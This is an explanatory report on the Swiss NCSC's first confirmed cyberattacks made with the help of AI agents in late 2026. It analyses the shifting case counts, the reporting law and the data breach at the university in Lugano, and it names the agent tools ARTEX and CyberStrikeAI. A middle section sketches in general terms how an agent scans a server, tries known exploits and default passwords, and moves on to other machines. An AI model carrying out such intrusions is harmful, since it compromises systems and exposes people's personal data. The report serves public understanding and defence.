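# Switzerland's first confirmed cyberattacks with AI agents, November 2026

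## What are the Swiss NCSC, critical infrastructure and AI hacking agents?

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed cyberattacks using AI agents, programs that let a language model carry out a task step by step with software tools. Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, reported five cases and four break-ins, two of them at operators of critical infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026). Several terms in these announcements have narrower or wider meanings than in ordinary speech, so the figures are easy to misread.

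### The Swiss NCSC

The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the federal government's cybersecurity office. It is called the Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit (BACS) in German and the Office fédéral de la cybersécurité (OFCS) in French, both of which mean "Federal Office for Cybersecurity". Its names in the national languages changed when it became a federal office within the defence department (DDPS), but its English name stayed the same. A British agency has the same initials, so "Swiss NCSC" is the clearer short form.

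The office's work is mostly analysis, warning and advice. Parliament set out its tasks in the *Bundesgesetz über die Informationssicherheit* (2020), or Information Security Act. The office studies cyber incidents and software weaknesses, warns the public and organisations in immediate danger, publishes recommendations, receives reports of attacks and supports operators of critical infrastructure. It offers those operators free technical information and detection tools, which they don't have to use. It needs an operator's consent to examine the operator's systems after an incident.

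The NCSC's binding powers over operators concern reporting. It can rule that an organisation must report attacks, and it can order an organisation to file an overdue report. The Act's chapter on cyber threats does not let it order a hospital or a canton to install an update or switch off a server, though some sectors, such as electricity, have their own binding security rules. When the NCSC learns of a weakness in a software product, it gives the maker a deadline to fix it, normally 90 days, and may publish the weakness if the maker misses the deadline.

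This division of labour seems likely to last. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, has put a draft law out for consultation that would widen the reporting duty and give the office more scope to collect and pass on information. But according to Digitec's *New draft law*, operators would still be responsible for securing their systems.

### Who counts as a critical infrastructure operator

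The Act defines critical infrastructure as drinking water and energy supply, information, communication and transport infrastructure, and any other processes, systems and facilities that are essential to the economy or the well-being of the population. It also lists 21 groups of authorities and organisations that must report cyberattacks. These include banks, insurers, listed hospitals, drug makers, the national broadcaster, and companies whose failure would cause serious shortages of everyday necessities.

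The Federal Council's *Verordnung über die Cybersicherheit* (Cybersecurity Ordinance, 2025) then exempted organisations whose failure would do little harm. Four kinds of organisation are worth checking against both texts, because it is not obvious that they are covered and the Swiss figures depend on whether they are.

| Organisation | Does the reporting duty apply? | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
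| Universities | Yes | Those with fewer than 2,000 students |
| Cantonal administrations | Yes, as do federal and communal authorities | No exemption by size |
| Postal services | Yes, for providers on the register of the postal regulator | Those with fewer than 50 staff in that business and no more than CHF 10 million in turnover or total assets there |
| IT providers | Only some: among others telecoms companies, cloud and data centre operators, digital security services, and certain makers of hardware and software | Cloud, security and data centre operators that do no paid work for third parties |

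The last row is hard to match to the list, which has no general entry for IT providers. The list includes cloud companies headquartered in Switzerland. It also covers the maker of software used by a waterworks, if the software allows remote maintenance. A three-person firm that sets up laptops for local businesses does not clearly fit any entry. But the Swiss NCSC's *FAQ* on the reporting duty contains a broader rule that a provider must report an attack on itself if its customers count as critical infrastructure. How an IT company is classified in the statistics may therefore depend on its customers, and two officials could reasonably classify the same case differently.

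Because the list is so broad, a "critical infrastructure operator" that suffers a break-in may be a village administration with a dozen employees. The label alone does not show that an intruder came near the controls of a dam or a power grid.

### The duty to report

Critical infrastructure operators have had to report cyberattacks since 1 April 2025. They must submit a first report within 24 hours of discovering an attack and then have 14 days to complete it, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure mandatory from 1 April 2025* (2025).

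Not every intrusion is reportable. The Act has four triggers, and the Bundesrat filled in their meaning in the ordinance:

- The attack endangers the operator's ability to function. This is the case if system failures affect staff or outsiders, or if the operator can keep going only with emergency plans.
- Information has leaked or changed. It is enough that an unauthorised person has looked at information relevant to the business.
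- The attack went unnoticed for a long time, which means more than 90 days.
- The attackers used blackmail, threats or coercion against the organisation or people working for it.

The Bundesversammlung also limited the reporting duty by defining a cyberattack as a deliberately caused incident that impairs the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information, or the ability to trace how someone has handled it. On that wording, an attempt that the defences block is not a cyberattack, and the operator need not report it. Reports under the duty are therefore likely to contain many successful attacks and few failed ones, whatever the true ratio.

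An operator must report how the attack was carried out and what it knows about the attacker. Neither the Act nor the ordinance has a separate item for the use of AI, so the office learns of it only if someone notices and reports it, or if the office's own analysts find it.

Fines have been possible since 1 October 2025, but only after several steps. The government's bill, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über die Informationssicherheit beim Bund*, contains the penalty articles. If the office sees signs that an operator has failed to report an attack, it first informs the operator and sets a deadline. If the operator misses it, the office issues a formal order with a second deadline and a warning of the penalty. Only a person who then deliberately ignores the order risks a fine, of up to CHF 100,000. The law firm CMS notes in *Failure to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*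 that the fine falls on the responsible individuals, who may be board members, managers or employees. The authorities can charge the company instead if the fine is no more than CHF 20,000 and finding the responsible person would take disproportionate effort. The office does not actively check whether operators comply.

Other firms have no duty under this law, but the office encourages them to report voluntarily and accepts anonymous reports. A count that combines the two groups is therefore probably more complete for the operators than for other firms. The office may publish information about incidents but may not identify victims without their consent.

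### The security terms, and one webmail server

An *internet-facing system* is one that anyone can reach over the internet. For example, a joinery might run an email server in its office and let staff log in through a web page from home and from building sites. The server is internet-facing because anyone in the world can open that login page. The joinery's accounting computer is not, because only machines inside the office can reach it.

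Now suppose the webmail program contains an error that lets a visitor skip the password check by sending a specially written request. The error is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The way a program is set up can also create a vulnerability, even if the program works as its maker intended. For example, the joinery might still be using the administrator password printed in the manual.

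When the maker learns of the programming error, it writes a *patch*, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects the joinery only once somebody installs it. It does not change the password from the manual, and it may not remove an intruder who got in the week before.

If attackers use the error before any fix exists, it is a *zero-day*. The joinery then has no patch to install, but it could still take the server offline or restrict who can reach it. Once a patch is out, the error becomes a known vulnerability, and servers without the patch stay open to it. The Swiss NCSC's advisory of 24 November, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, names default or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities as examples of what AI agents exploit, but does not mention zero-days.

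A *compromise* is unauthorised access to a computer system. If a stranger logs in to the joinery's webmail, the server is compromised, even if the stranger copies nothing and the email keeps working. In the Swiss announcements, "successful attack" means only that a system was compromised. Such an attack may cause no damage, and it may not meet the threshold for a mandatory report.

The joinery might also pay a specialist to try to break in and write down what worked, which is called a *penetration test*. The specialist may use the same programs as a criminal and send the same requests to the same login page, but has the owner's permission.

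### Two limits of 24 hours

Swiss law requires critical infrastructure operators to report a cyberattack within 24 hours of discovering it. Separately, the Swiss NCSC advises companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of their release, even if no attack has happened. The reporting law sets no fine for missing this recommended patching deadline.

Both 24-hour periods can apply to a cantonal administration in the same week. If a maker releases a critical update for its webmail program on Monday at nine, the advice is to install it by Tuesday at nine. If the administration finds on Thursday afternoon that someone has been reading its files, it must report this by Friday afternoon. The joinery gets the same advice on updates but has no duty to report.

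### What an AI agent is

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that responds to written input with text, including program code and commands. It does not act on other computers by itself. An *AI agent* is a program that lets a language model choose an action, run it with software tools and use the result to choose the next one.

An agent might attack the joinery as follows. The attacker gives it the server's address and the goal of getting in. The model first calls a scanning tool, which lists the services running at that address, including the webmail program and its version number. The model looks up that version, finds a known vulnerability and runs a program to exploit it. The server returns an error because the joinery installed the patch last month. The model reads the error and tries the product's default passwords instead. One of them works, and the model then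 reads the server's settings and looks for other machines it can reach from there.

Hackers have automated parts of this for decades, so automation alone does not make something an agent. A fixed scanning script can try a million addresses in a night, but its author decides in advance what it sends and which responses count as a hit. A script written to test for that one vulnerability would record a failure at the patched server and go on to the next address. It would get to the passwords only if its author had written that step too.

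A chatbot may suggest the same steps an agent would take, but the person using it types the commands, reads the output, pastes error messages into the chat and decides whether to follow the next suggestion. The work therefore moves at human speed and stops when the person sleeps.

The NCSC calls the software in the Swiss cases an "agentic offensive framework", a term it applied to AI agents that search for vulnerabilities on their own, select attack tools, evaluate the results, and plan and carry out the next steps. It gave ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of agents accessible over the internet. According to the NCSC, such agents often find and exploit a weak system in a fraction of the time a human would take, and they can switch to another known method when a defence stops them. The office also called them dual-use because both penetration testers and intruders can run them.

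The definition doesn't specify how much a human does. Someone has to start the agent and choose its target or range of targets, but that person may approve every step or none. According to the advisory, the attacks took place "with the assistance of an AI agent", which would fit an operator who stepped in often or one who only started the agent.

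## What did Switzerland confirm, and why did the figures change?

The Swiss NCSC publicly described the attacks four times between 24 November and 6 December 2026. At first it said that all the attacks it knew of had succeeded, without saying how many there were. It then said that four of five had succeeded, then three of ten, then at least four of twelve. The figures probably changed mostly because the office changed what it was counting, though it has not confirmed this.

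### Four announcements in two weeks

In its advisory of 24 November, the NCSC wrote that it had received its first reports of such attacks "in recent days". The victims were companies and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors, and the attackers had got into the victim's systems in every case known to the office. A day later, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) gave the success rate as 100% in its headline, although nobody outside the office knew how many cases that figure was based on.

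*Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Schütz gave the public broadcaster SRF a figure of five confirmed cases, including four break-ins. Three of the five targets were critical infrastructure operators, and the attackers got into two of them. The attacks on the other two targets must therefore both have succeeded. These targets must be the small and medium-sized companies that, according to Schütz, had come forward voluntarily.

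Constantin dates the interview to Thursday 26 November, while YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026) dates it to Wednesday evening. Wednesday looks more likely, because a news agency story in Blick's *Des agents IA attaquent pour la première fois des réseaux clés* (2026) already mentioned five cases on Thursday morning.

"Four of five" does not match "all". Constantin also noticed the discrepancy and found no explanation in SRF's report. The simplest explanation is that the office received a report of a failed attack after publishing the advisory. Both statements would then have been correct when the office made them. The office may instead have revised its assessment of one case.

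SRF published a second report about a week later. According to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026), the office now confirmed attacks on ten institutions in four sectors, three of them successful. ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques par agents IA* (2026) has the same figures, but it is a French adaptation of the Netzwoche article, so it is not independent confirmation.

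The newspaper NZZ am Sonntag first reported a higher count on Sunday 6 December, and a spokeswoman for the office gave details to the Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA. The office had received twelve notifications of AI-agent attacks on critical infrastructure. La Télé published the agency's story in French as *Cyberattaques liées à l'IA en Suisse* (2026), and Inside IT published it in German a day later as *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026).

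| Date | Who gave the figures | Cases | Successful | Which organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Swiss NCSC, in its advisory | No number | All | Companies and critical infrastructure operators, at least two sectors |
| 26 November (or the evening before) | Schütz, to SRF | 5 | 4 | 3 critical infrastructure operators (2 successful) and 2 other companies (both successful) |
| 2 December | Swiss NCSC, to SRF | 10 | 3 | Institutions in four sectors |
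| 6 and 7 December | Swiss NCSC, to Keystone-SDA | 12 | At least 4, including a paid test | Critical infrastructure only |

According to the advisory, the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October. Some press coverage mistakenly linked October or the doubling to attacks instead. Blick wrote of five attacks since October, and Inside IT put the words "doubling of the number of attacks" above a paragraph of its December story. The office has not published monthly attack figures, so it is not possible to say that attacks doubled over that period.

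### The breakdown by sector

The two December counts are close enough to compare line by line.

| Sector | 2 December: cases | Successful | 7 December: cases | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonal authorities | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| IT service provider | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial companies | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Postal sector | – | – | 1 | 1 (paid test) |
| Not described | – | – | 1 | Unknown |
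| Total | 10 | 3 | 12 | At least 4 |

The cases the spokeswoman described add up to eleven, and neither La Télé nor Inside IT gives a sector or an outcome for the twelfth. The office may have only just received that notification, or naming the sector might have made the victim easy to identify, but these are guesses.

The postal case came out of a *bug bounty* programme, in which an organisation invites outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities and pays them for what they find. Inside IT reported that the researchers were paid for this result. They got into a system with the help of an AI agent, so the case is evidence about what the tools can do, but not about criminals, because the organisation had invited the attempt.

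It is unclear why a paid test is among the notifications. In a conventional penetration test, the client usually knows who will attack and in which week. A bug bounty is open to researchers on an ongoing basis, so the organisation's defenders may see an intrusion before they hear from the researcher who caused it. The operator could then report the intrusion before learning that it was a test. The twelve notifications should not be read as twelve hostile attacks. Without the postal case there are eleven, of which three succeeded, seven failed and one has no published outcome.

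### Why "four of five" and "three of ten" seem to conflict

The number of successful attacks fell from four to three, which new failed attacks can't explain. Five more failures would have changed the office's figures from four of five to four of ten, because a break-in that happened in November would still count in December. Either the office withdrew a case, or the two counts cover different groups of victims.

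The second explanation fits the numbers well. If the December counts include only critical infrastructure and leave out the small firms that reported voluntarily, the comparable figures from Schütz's interview are the three infrastructure cases, two of them successful. The count then only rises, first to ten cases with three successes and then to twelve with at least four. The office would have added seven cases between the interview and 2 December, one of them successful.

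Some direct evidence also supports this reading. La Télé and Inside IT both describe the twelve notifications as concerning critical infrastructure. The ten cases of 2 December reappear among those twelve with the same sectors and outcomes, so the ten are unlikely to have covered a wider group. The NCSC also tends to keep the two kinds of report apart. *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026), the summary of its half-yearly report, presents reportable attacks on critical infrastructure and voluntary reports as separate categories.

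The exclusion of the small firms is still an inference. Netzwoche wrote of "institutions" without saying whether the office had left anyone out, and the office has not explained publicly why the figures differ. If the ten were a complete national count, the office must have dropped or downgraded at least one of the four successes from November.

The IT service provider complicates the picture. A small IT company could have been one of the two voluntary cases in November and have moved into the critical infrastructure group by December, since its classification may depend on who its customers are. That would change the total:

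- If the IT provider was one of the two November companies, the office knew of at least eleven cases by 2 December, four of them successful.
- If both November companies are missing from the later count, it knew of at least twelve cases, five of them successful.

In both versions, the success rate is about 40%, compared with 80% in the first interview and 30% in the second SRF report. The office may have received more voluntary reports since then, but it has given no new figure for them.

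### What such small numbers can support

Five or ten cases, even if counted consistently, would provide little evidence of how often these attacks succeed. If each attack has the same chance of success and the known cases are a random sample of all attacks, an exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well.

For four successes in five, the lower limit is the success rate p at which there is a 2.5% chance of four or more successes. Solving 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025 gives p = 0.284. The upper limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of four or fewer successes. Solving 1 − p⁵ = 0.025 gives p = 0.995. The interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. The same method gives about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten.

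These ranges overlap between 28% and 65%, so a single unchanging success rate could have produced both results. At a rate of 50%, for example, four or more successes in five would occur about 19% of the time, and three or fewer in ten about 17% of the time, so neither result would be unusual. The headline figure of 100% is no more certain. If it rested on four cases, as Schütz's numbers suggest, its interval would run from about 40% to 100%.

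The calculation generously assumes that every case is independent of the others, but the cases at the six cantonal authorities may not be. If one attacker pointed one agent at a list of cantonal websites, or if several of those authorities run the same well-maintained software, then five failures provide little more evidence than one. The two sets of cases also overlap to an unknown extent, which rules out a standard test of whether the rate really changed.

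### Who notices and who reports

The office's cases are not a random sample, and this is a larger problem than sampling error. The office counts an attack only if someone notices it, suspects that an AI agent was involved and reports it. Break-ins are more likely than failed attempts to meet all three conditions.

The effect can be strong. In an invented example, attackers use AI agents against 200 Swiss organisations and get into 20 of them, a true success rate of 10%. Of the 20 victims, four notice and report the attack. Of the 180 that kept the attackers out, one reports the attack and the rest see nothing worth mentioning. The office has five cases, four of them successful, so the apparent success rate is 80%.

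Now the office issues a warning. The organisations check their logs, and six more report attacks they had fended off. The office then has eleven cases, four of them successful attacks, so the apparent success rate drops to 36% although the true rate is still 10%.

More data of the same kind would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If the office had 500 reports with 400 successes, a hundred times the numbers in the first half of the example, the exact interval would shrink to roughly 76% to 83%.

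Something like this may have happened in Switzerland. Seven of the ten attacks in the 2 December count failed, and the reporting duty, as worded, does not cover attempts that the defences block, so at least some of these operators probably reported without having to. According to the 24 November advisory, the office shares technical indicators for detecting such AI tools with critical infrastructure operators. An operator that searched its logs for those indicators could find a failed attempt that it would otherwise have missed. The advisory doesn't mention sharing them with small firms. If the office doesn't, failed attacks on those firms are less likely to come to light.

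According to YAC News, the office received 200 mandatory reports from critical infrastructure operators in the first half of 2026, or about 15 every two weeks. Twelve notifications about AI agents alone, in not much more than two weeks, is a lot by comparison. The count alone is not enough to tell whether there was a real wave of attacks or whether operators had begun to report things they used to ignore, or to describe as AI-assisted what they would earlier have called an automated scan.

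For other companies, the AI cases are a tiny share of all reports. YAC News gives 27,128 voluntary reports for the same six months, more than 1,000 a week on average. Netzwoche's *Cyberbedrohungen setzen die Schweiz weiter unter Druck* (2026) described the volume in that period as stable, but by October the office had received 1,587 in a single week, the most since at least the start of 2025, according to Inside IT's *Meldungen von Cybervorfällen beim Bund erreichen Rekordhoch* (2026). These reports come from private individuals as well as firms and, according to NCSC's *Current figures*, include incidents that someone caught early enough to prevent any damage. A failed AI attack on a small firm could therefore be among them, unrecognised.

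The bias could instead make the attacks look less successful than they are, because an intruder who quietly copies a few files may never be noticed, while a clumsy failed attempt can set off alarms. The success rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Automated programs probe internet-facing systems all the time, and an agent that looks at a login page and moves on could count as a failed attack or as nothing at all. Depending on that choice, the same month of activity could have a success rate of 30% or a small fraction of 1%.

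The reports support a more modest claim. The office judges that attackers used AI agents against several Swiss organisations, and some of those attacks worked. One well-documented case would be enough to support this claim, regardless of the success rate.

### "With the assistance of" and "first confirmed"

The office's wording was more careful than that of some headlines. Its phrase "with the assistance of an AI agent", which has an exact equivalent in the German text, BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, describes attackers using the software. Kleinschmidt (2026), in *«Wendepunkt»: Erstmals greifen KI-Agenten kritische Infrastrukturen in der Schweiz an*, described the agents themselves as the attackers, as did the headline of Swiss IT Magazine's *BACS bestätigt erfolgreiche Hackerangriffe von KI-Agenten*, which translates as "successful hacker attacks by AI agents".

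Nothing in the official account indicates that AI agents chose Swiss targets on their own initiative, although those headlines could give that impression. The advisory describes such agents in general terms and does not specify which steps an agent performed in any particular Swiss case, so it is unclear how much of the work the agents did.

The office's own text goes further in one place, where it states that the use of AI agents "led to" the compromise of the victims' systems. Taken literally, this means that the agents caused the compromise. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the same attackers would have failed, or never have tried, without the agents, since a person can also type in a default password. The office may have meant only that the attacks involving agents succeeded.

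"First confirmed" refers to when the office first recognised AI use in reports from Switzerland. Earlier attacks may have involved agents without the victim or the office realising it, particularly since the reporting rules do not require information about AI use. The Swiss cases were also not the first in the world. In August, Netzwoche's *Hacker greifen Regierung mit Team von KI-Agenten an* (2026) covered a suspected attack on government systems in Taiwan. According to the security company Dream, up to eight agents worked at the same time in that attack. Quartz had reported on a China-backed group that used AI against about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. On 23 November, one day before the Swiss advisory, Italy's cyber incident response team described mass break-ins with AI agents. According to YAC News, the Swiss office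 drew no link between those campaigns and its own cases.

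## Who was attacked, and what harm was done?

Attackers had broken into two critical infrastructure operators by 26 November. In its advisory, the Swiss NCSC said the victims' IT systems had been compromised. Constantin reported that Schütz told SRF the attacks had caused no major outages and the attackers' identity was still unknown. The NCSC has not named the operators or said how the intruders got in, what data they saw or copied, or how long they had access.

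An attack can do serious harm without causing a major outage. For example, an intruder who wants to copy ten years of personnel files does not need to interrupt anything, and has good reason not to. Schütz's wording also does not rule out small disruptions.

If the two operators were required to report, at least one of the four legal triggers applied. Since there was no major outage, the most likely trigger seems to be that information was leaked or altered. This is only a guess, because operators may also report attacks voluntarily.

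It is also unclear how the attackers got in. The NCSC advisory gives weak passwords and known flaws as examples of what such agents exploit, but that passage is about the tools in general. YAC News wrote that the agents in the Swiss cases had exploited these weaknesses. That may well be how the attackers got into both operators, but the NCSC has not said so.

By 2 December the office knew of successful attacks on a cantonal authority, an IT service provider and an educational institution. The two operators are probably two of these three, because the count should still include any break-in from November unless the office has withdrawn or reclassified a case.

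An attack on a cantonal authority could expose data that residents had no choice about handing over. An intruder who breaks into an IT provider may also be able to reach its customers' systems. The office has not said whether this happened.

Even less is public about the small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily. The office has not described their lines of business or any damage they suffered. According to Netzwoche, the office knew of no targeted attacks of this kind on private individuals' online banking by early December.

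### Why the office does not name the victims

The office treats reports as confidential and does not comment on individual incidents or the organisations involved. According to Inside IT, it publishes information about an incident only if this helps to protect others or the victims agree, and it would not name the cantonal authority that attackers had broken into. Schütz gave SRF another reason, according to YAC News: the victims have the right to speak for themselves.

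The main argument for this policy is that the office depends on organisations to report attacks. A small company that expects to be named in the newspaper has a reason to keep quiet, and without voluntary reports Schütz would have had three cases to announce instead of five. Even operators with a duty to report have some freedom in practice, because the office does not actively check whether they comply. Publicity can also make an attack worse by showing other attackers where to look if the weakness is still open.

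But this secrecy also disadvantages people who never agreed to it. An IT provider's customers might want to cut a remote connection the same evening, before the provider has decided what to tell them. Other organisations that run the same software would like to know which product was involved. Outsiders also can't check the office's account. When the number of successful attacks fell from four to three, nobody outside the office could look at the cases to find out why.

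The office could avoid much of this conflict by publishing technical details without names, such as the product, the version, whether a patch existed and how long the break-in took. Its policy seems to allow this, since such details would help others protect themselves. But Switzerland has only 26 cantons and about a dozen universities, so even a short description of a university's hacked system might identify the university. The risk is much lower for a guessed password at one of the country's many small companies, so the case for publishing more seems strong there.

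The policy applies only to the office, so a hacked organisation can still inform its customers or the press, and at least one has done so.

### Electricity, water and telecoms were only examples

The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) reported, citing SRF, that the affected sectors "included electricity, water and telecommunications providers". Some readers will have concluded that AI agents had attacked Swiss power and water suppliers.

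SRF's wording does not support this. Cedar News' *Fünf bestätigte Fälle* (2026) carried what appear to be the original German sentences. The first describes three operators of critical infrastructure as victims. The next begins "Dazu gehören beispielsweise" ("these include, for example") and lists electricity and water suppliers or telecoms providers.

Grammatically, "these" could mean the three victims or critical infrastructure in general, but the sentence makes much better sense as an explanation of critical infrastructure, an unfamiliar term. "For example" would be an odd way to introduce a complete list of three, and a list of actual victims would normally end in "and", not "or". Constantin also read it as an explanation, and wrote that critical infrastructure in Switzerland includes such suppliers. Still, it is easy to match the three examples to the three victims, particularly in translation.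 The Next Web ran the article under a photograph of the Verzasca dam in Ticino, which could give a hasty reader the same wrong idea.

The later figures are stronger evidence than the grammar. None of the ten cases in the 2 December count was at an electricity or water supplier. The office could conceivably have counted a telecoms company as the IT provider, but it has not said so. One of the twelve notifications in the next count has no published sector, but it probably arrived after 2 December, so it would not be one of the three from November.

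SRF's choice of examples made the mistake more alarming. *Cross-border cyberthreats require international solutions*, an article that covers the new reporting duty, illustrates the same term with energy and drinking water suppliers, transport companies, and cantonal and local administrations. If SRF had mentioned only the administrations, the same misreading would have been fairly close to the truth.

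### Office computers and plant equipment

A successful attack on a water supplier would not necessarily endanger the water, because a typical supplier has two kinds of computer system. Office staff use *information technology* (IT), the ordinary computers that handle email, invoices and personnel files. The pumping station uses *operational technology* (OT), in which small industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and switch the pumps and valves while staff watch the readings in a control room.

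Suppose an intruder guesses the password to a clerk's webmail. To interfere with the water supply, the intruder would still have to:

- find a connection from the office network to the plant network, such as a laptop that an engineer uses for remote maintenance;
- obtain a login that works on the plant side;
- learn enough about the plant to know what each pump and valve does;
- get past protections that do not depend on the network, such as mechanical relief valves and staff who can run the pumps by hand.

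How hard this is depends on the plant. A well-run site may have almost no connection between its office and its controllers. At a neglected one, they may share a network, or a controller may be exposed to the internet with a default password, so the intruder doesn't need to go through the office.

An attack confined to the office network can also interrupt a service. A supplier that no longer trusts that network might shut down parts of the plant as a precaution, or it might be unable to send out repair crews because the job list is on a locked server. An intruder could also look around a control system and leave everything running. The presence or absence of an outage therefore does not prove whether anyone reached the controllers.

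No source reports that an intruder in any of the Swiss cases reached the equipment that runs a power or water plant. In August, before the AI-agent cases, the office said there had so far been no targeted cyber sabotage against critical infrastructure, according to YAC News. The November advisory does not mention sabotage.

If the two operators were among the cantonal authority, the IT provider and the educational institution, the attackers may have had no such equipment to reach. The IT provider is a possible exception, because some providers maintain systems for utilities. For the other two, the more realistic harm is the loss of personal data.

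### The break-in at the university in Lugano

The Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), a university in the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino, is the only Swiss victim to have described such an attack in detail. It published a notice about the breach on 19 November, five days before the Swiss NCSC's advisory. Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026) reproduced much of the notice the same afternoon.

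According to the notice, unauthorised third parties had access to data between 9 and 17 November. They exploited a vulnerability in the online form software that the university used to collect scholarship requests, survey responses and certain kinds of job application. The server held people's answers and the documents they had attached.

The university did not publish a list of those documents. Job applicants usually attach a CV and certificates, and scholarship applicants often have to show what they or their parents earn, so a server like this can hold sensitive material. laRegione's *Attacco hacker all'Università della Svizzera italiana* (2026) reported that the university was still checking how sensitive the data was, how far the breach had gone and what risks it created for the people concerned.

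The university also did not say publicly whether a patch for the vulnerability existed when the attackers used it. The flaw could have been a known one that the university had not yet fixed, or a zero-day.

#### How staff noticed

Alan Valnegri, the university's operating director, gave more details a day later in Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026). He blamed AI agents, which he said constantly watch the network for vulnerabilities. In his account, they found and exploited a flaw in one of the university's programs, leaving traces in the form system and disrupting its service. The disruption made staff realise that something was wrong.

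The attack was noticed partly by luck, since an intruder who copied the same files without disturbing the form system might have gone undetected for longer. Valnegri said that the university's monitoring systems had protected it until then and that this was the first attack to get through, but he did not credit those systems with detecting it.

It is unclear how long the intrusion lasted. The university's notice gives a period "between" 9 and 17 November, while the article with Valnegri's interview dates the theft to "on" 9 and 17 November. The attackers may have had access for the whole nine days, or they may have entered twice, perhaps first to find the flaw and then to use it. The university's wording is more reliable, but it fits both possibilities. The university also wrote that it had ended the incident immediately, which must mean immediately after staff discovered it.

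#### What the university did

The IT department started its incident procedures and secured the server. The university informed the authorities and the people whose data might be affected, and brought in outside specialists to help find out what had happened. It also promised to strengthen its security.

Valnegri doubted that anyone would identify the attackers. The forensic analysis was still under way on 20 November, and he expected the trail to end at servers in places that guarantee anonymity. He gave the Netherlands as an example. Attackers can rent a server in another country or take over somebody else's, so a server's location is weak evidence of where they live or whom they work for.

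#### What "8,000 people" means

Corriere del Ticino reported that the university had alerted about 8,000 users. By December, Netzwoche, citing SRF, was making the stronger claim that the attackers had captured the data of around 8,000 users.

Until the university publishes the results of its analysis, 8,000 is best read as the number of people whose data was at risk, which may be higher than the number whose data was copied. An organisation that finds an intruder on a server will usually warn everyone with data there, because it doesn't yet know which files the intruder copied. The university's notice likewise referred to people whose data "could" have been compromised. The two numbers may be the same, since Valnegri told SRF that the attacker had accessed all the files at once.

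The Lugano breach involved far fewer people than a data theft in the canton of Vaud, though job and scholarship applications may reveal more about each person. Ticinonline's *Cyberattacco nel Canton Vaud* (2026) reported on 31 October that thieves in Vaud took data on 38,000 students and 3,500 teachers, including names, email addresses and the contents of requests. That theft is probably not one of the office's cases, because it became public more than three weeks before the office announced its first reports of attacks with AI agents.

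#### The risk of identity theft

Valnegri considered identity theft the greatest danger, according to Netzwoche. Someone could use the stolen data to submit applications to authorities, banks or insurers in a victim's name. He was describing a risk, not an actual case.

The university's advice addressed a related but different danger, phishing. It told people to beware of unexpected emails, calls and messages, not to open suspicious links or attachments, and not to give out passwords or personal information without checking who was asking. It told anyone asked for identity documents, bank details or payments to verify the request with the university through its official channels.

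This is sensible advice against *phishing*, in which a fraudster contacts the victim and tries to obtain money or a password. Stolen applications make phishing more convincing because the fraudster can, for example, name the scholarship the victim applied for in October and ask for an account number to pay it out.

The advice offers less protection against the fraud Valnegri feared most. A criminal who applies for a loan with a stolen CV and a copied identity card contacts the bank, not the victim. The victim could follow every instruction in the notice and still learn of the loan only when the first reminder arrives. Preventing this is mostly up to the bank, which has to check that the applicant is the person in the documents.

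The risk also lasts longer than the technical incident. The university could secure the server in a day, and a user can change a stolen password in a minute, but a date of birth never changes and an employment history does not go out of date quickly. A few months without known misuse would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody intends to misuse the data.

The affected people's rights do not depend on the Swiss NCSC, and its promise of confidentiality to organisations that report attacks is separate from those organisations' duties to the people whose data they hold. According to USI's *General Personal Data Protection Notice*, the university is an autonomous public body and processes personal data under Ticino's data protection law. Swiss federal law and the European Union's data protection regulation also apply in some situations.

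### Is the university one of the office's cases?

No source confirms that the Lugano breach is among the first five cases, or that the university is the "educational institution" in the December counts. Netzwoche discusses the university directly after the office's figures, so readers may infer a link, but it also notes that the office names no victims and that the university went public on its own.

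Fairly good circumstantial evidence suggests that the university is the educational institution in the office's count. The university had informed the authorities by 19 November, and on 24 November the office wrote that its first reports had arrived "in recent days". The university is large enough for the reporting duty to apply to it. Its operating director publicly blamed AI agents, and the attack succeeded, as did the one on the institution the office counted. The count includes only one educational institution, so if it isn't this university, another school or university must have suffered a successful AI-agent attack at about the same time, and the office must have left out the attack that newspapers had already reported.

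That is possible, because the university did not specify which authorities it informed on 19 November. The office may also have left the breach out because it examined the evidence and was less sure than Valnegri that an AI agent was involved.

If the university is in the count, it may also be one of the two critical infrastructure operators Schütz mentioned in his first interview. The dates allow this, and a brief disruption to a form system would fit his statement that there were no major outages. But the educational institution could also have been added to the count between 26 November and 2 December. In that case, the two operators would have been the cantonal authority and the IT provider, and nothing would be public about the harm to either.

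## What attack tools did the authorities name, and how do they work?

The Swiss NCSC named two tools, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, in its advisory of 24 November. It mentions them only as examples of available software, two paragraphs after describing the Swiss cases, and does not link either to a Swiss attack. ARTEX is widespread, so someone quite possibly used it against a Swiss authority, but the NCSC has not said which software the attackers used in any of the cases.

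According to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), people now often use the name ARTEX for any AI hacking tool, so even a victim who blames ARTEX may mean a different program.

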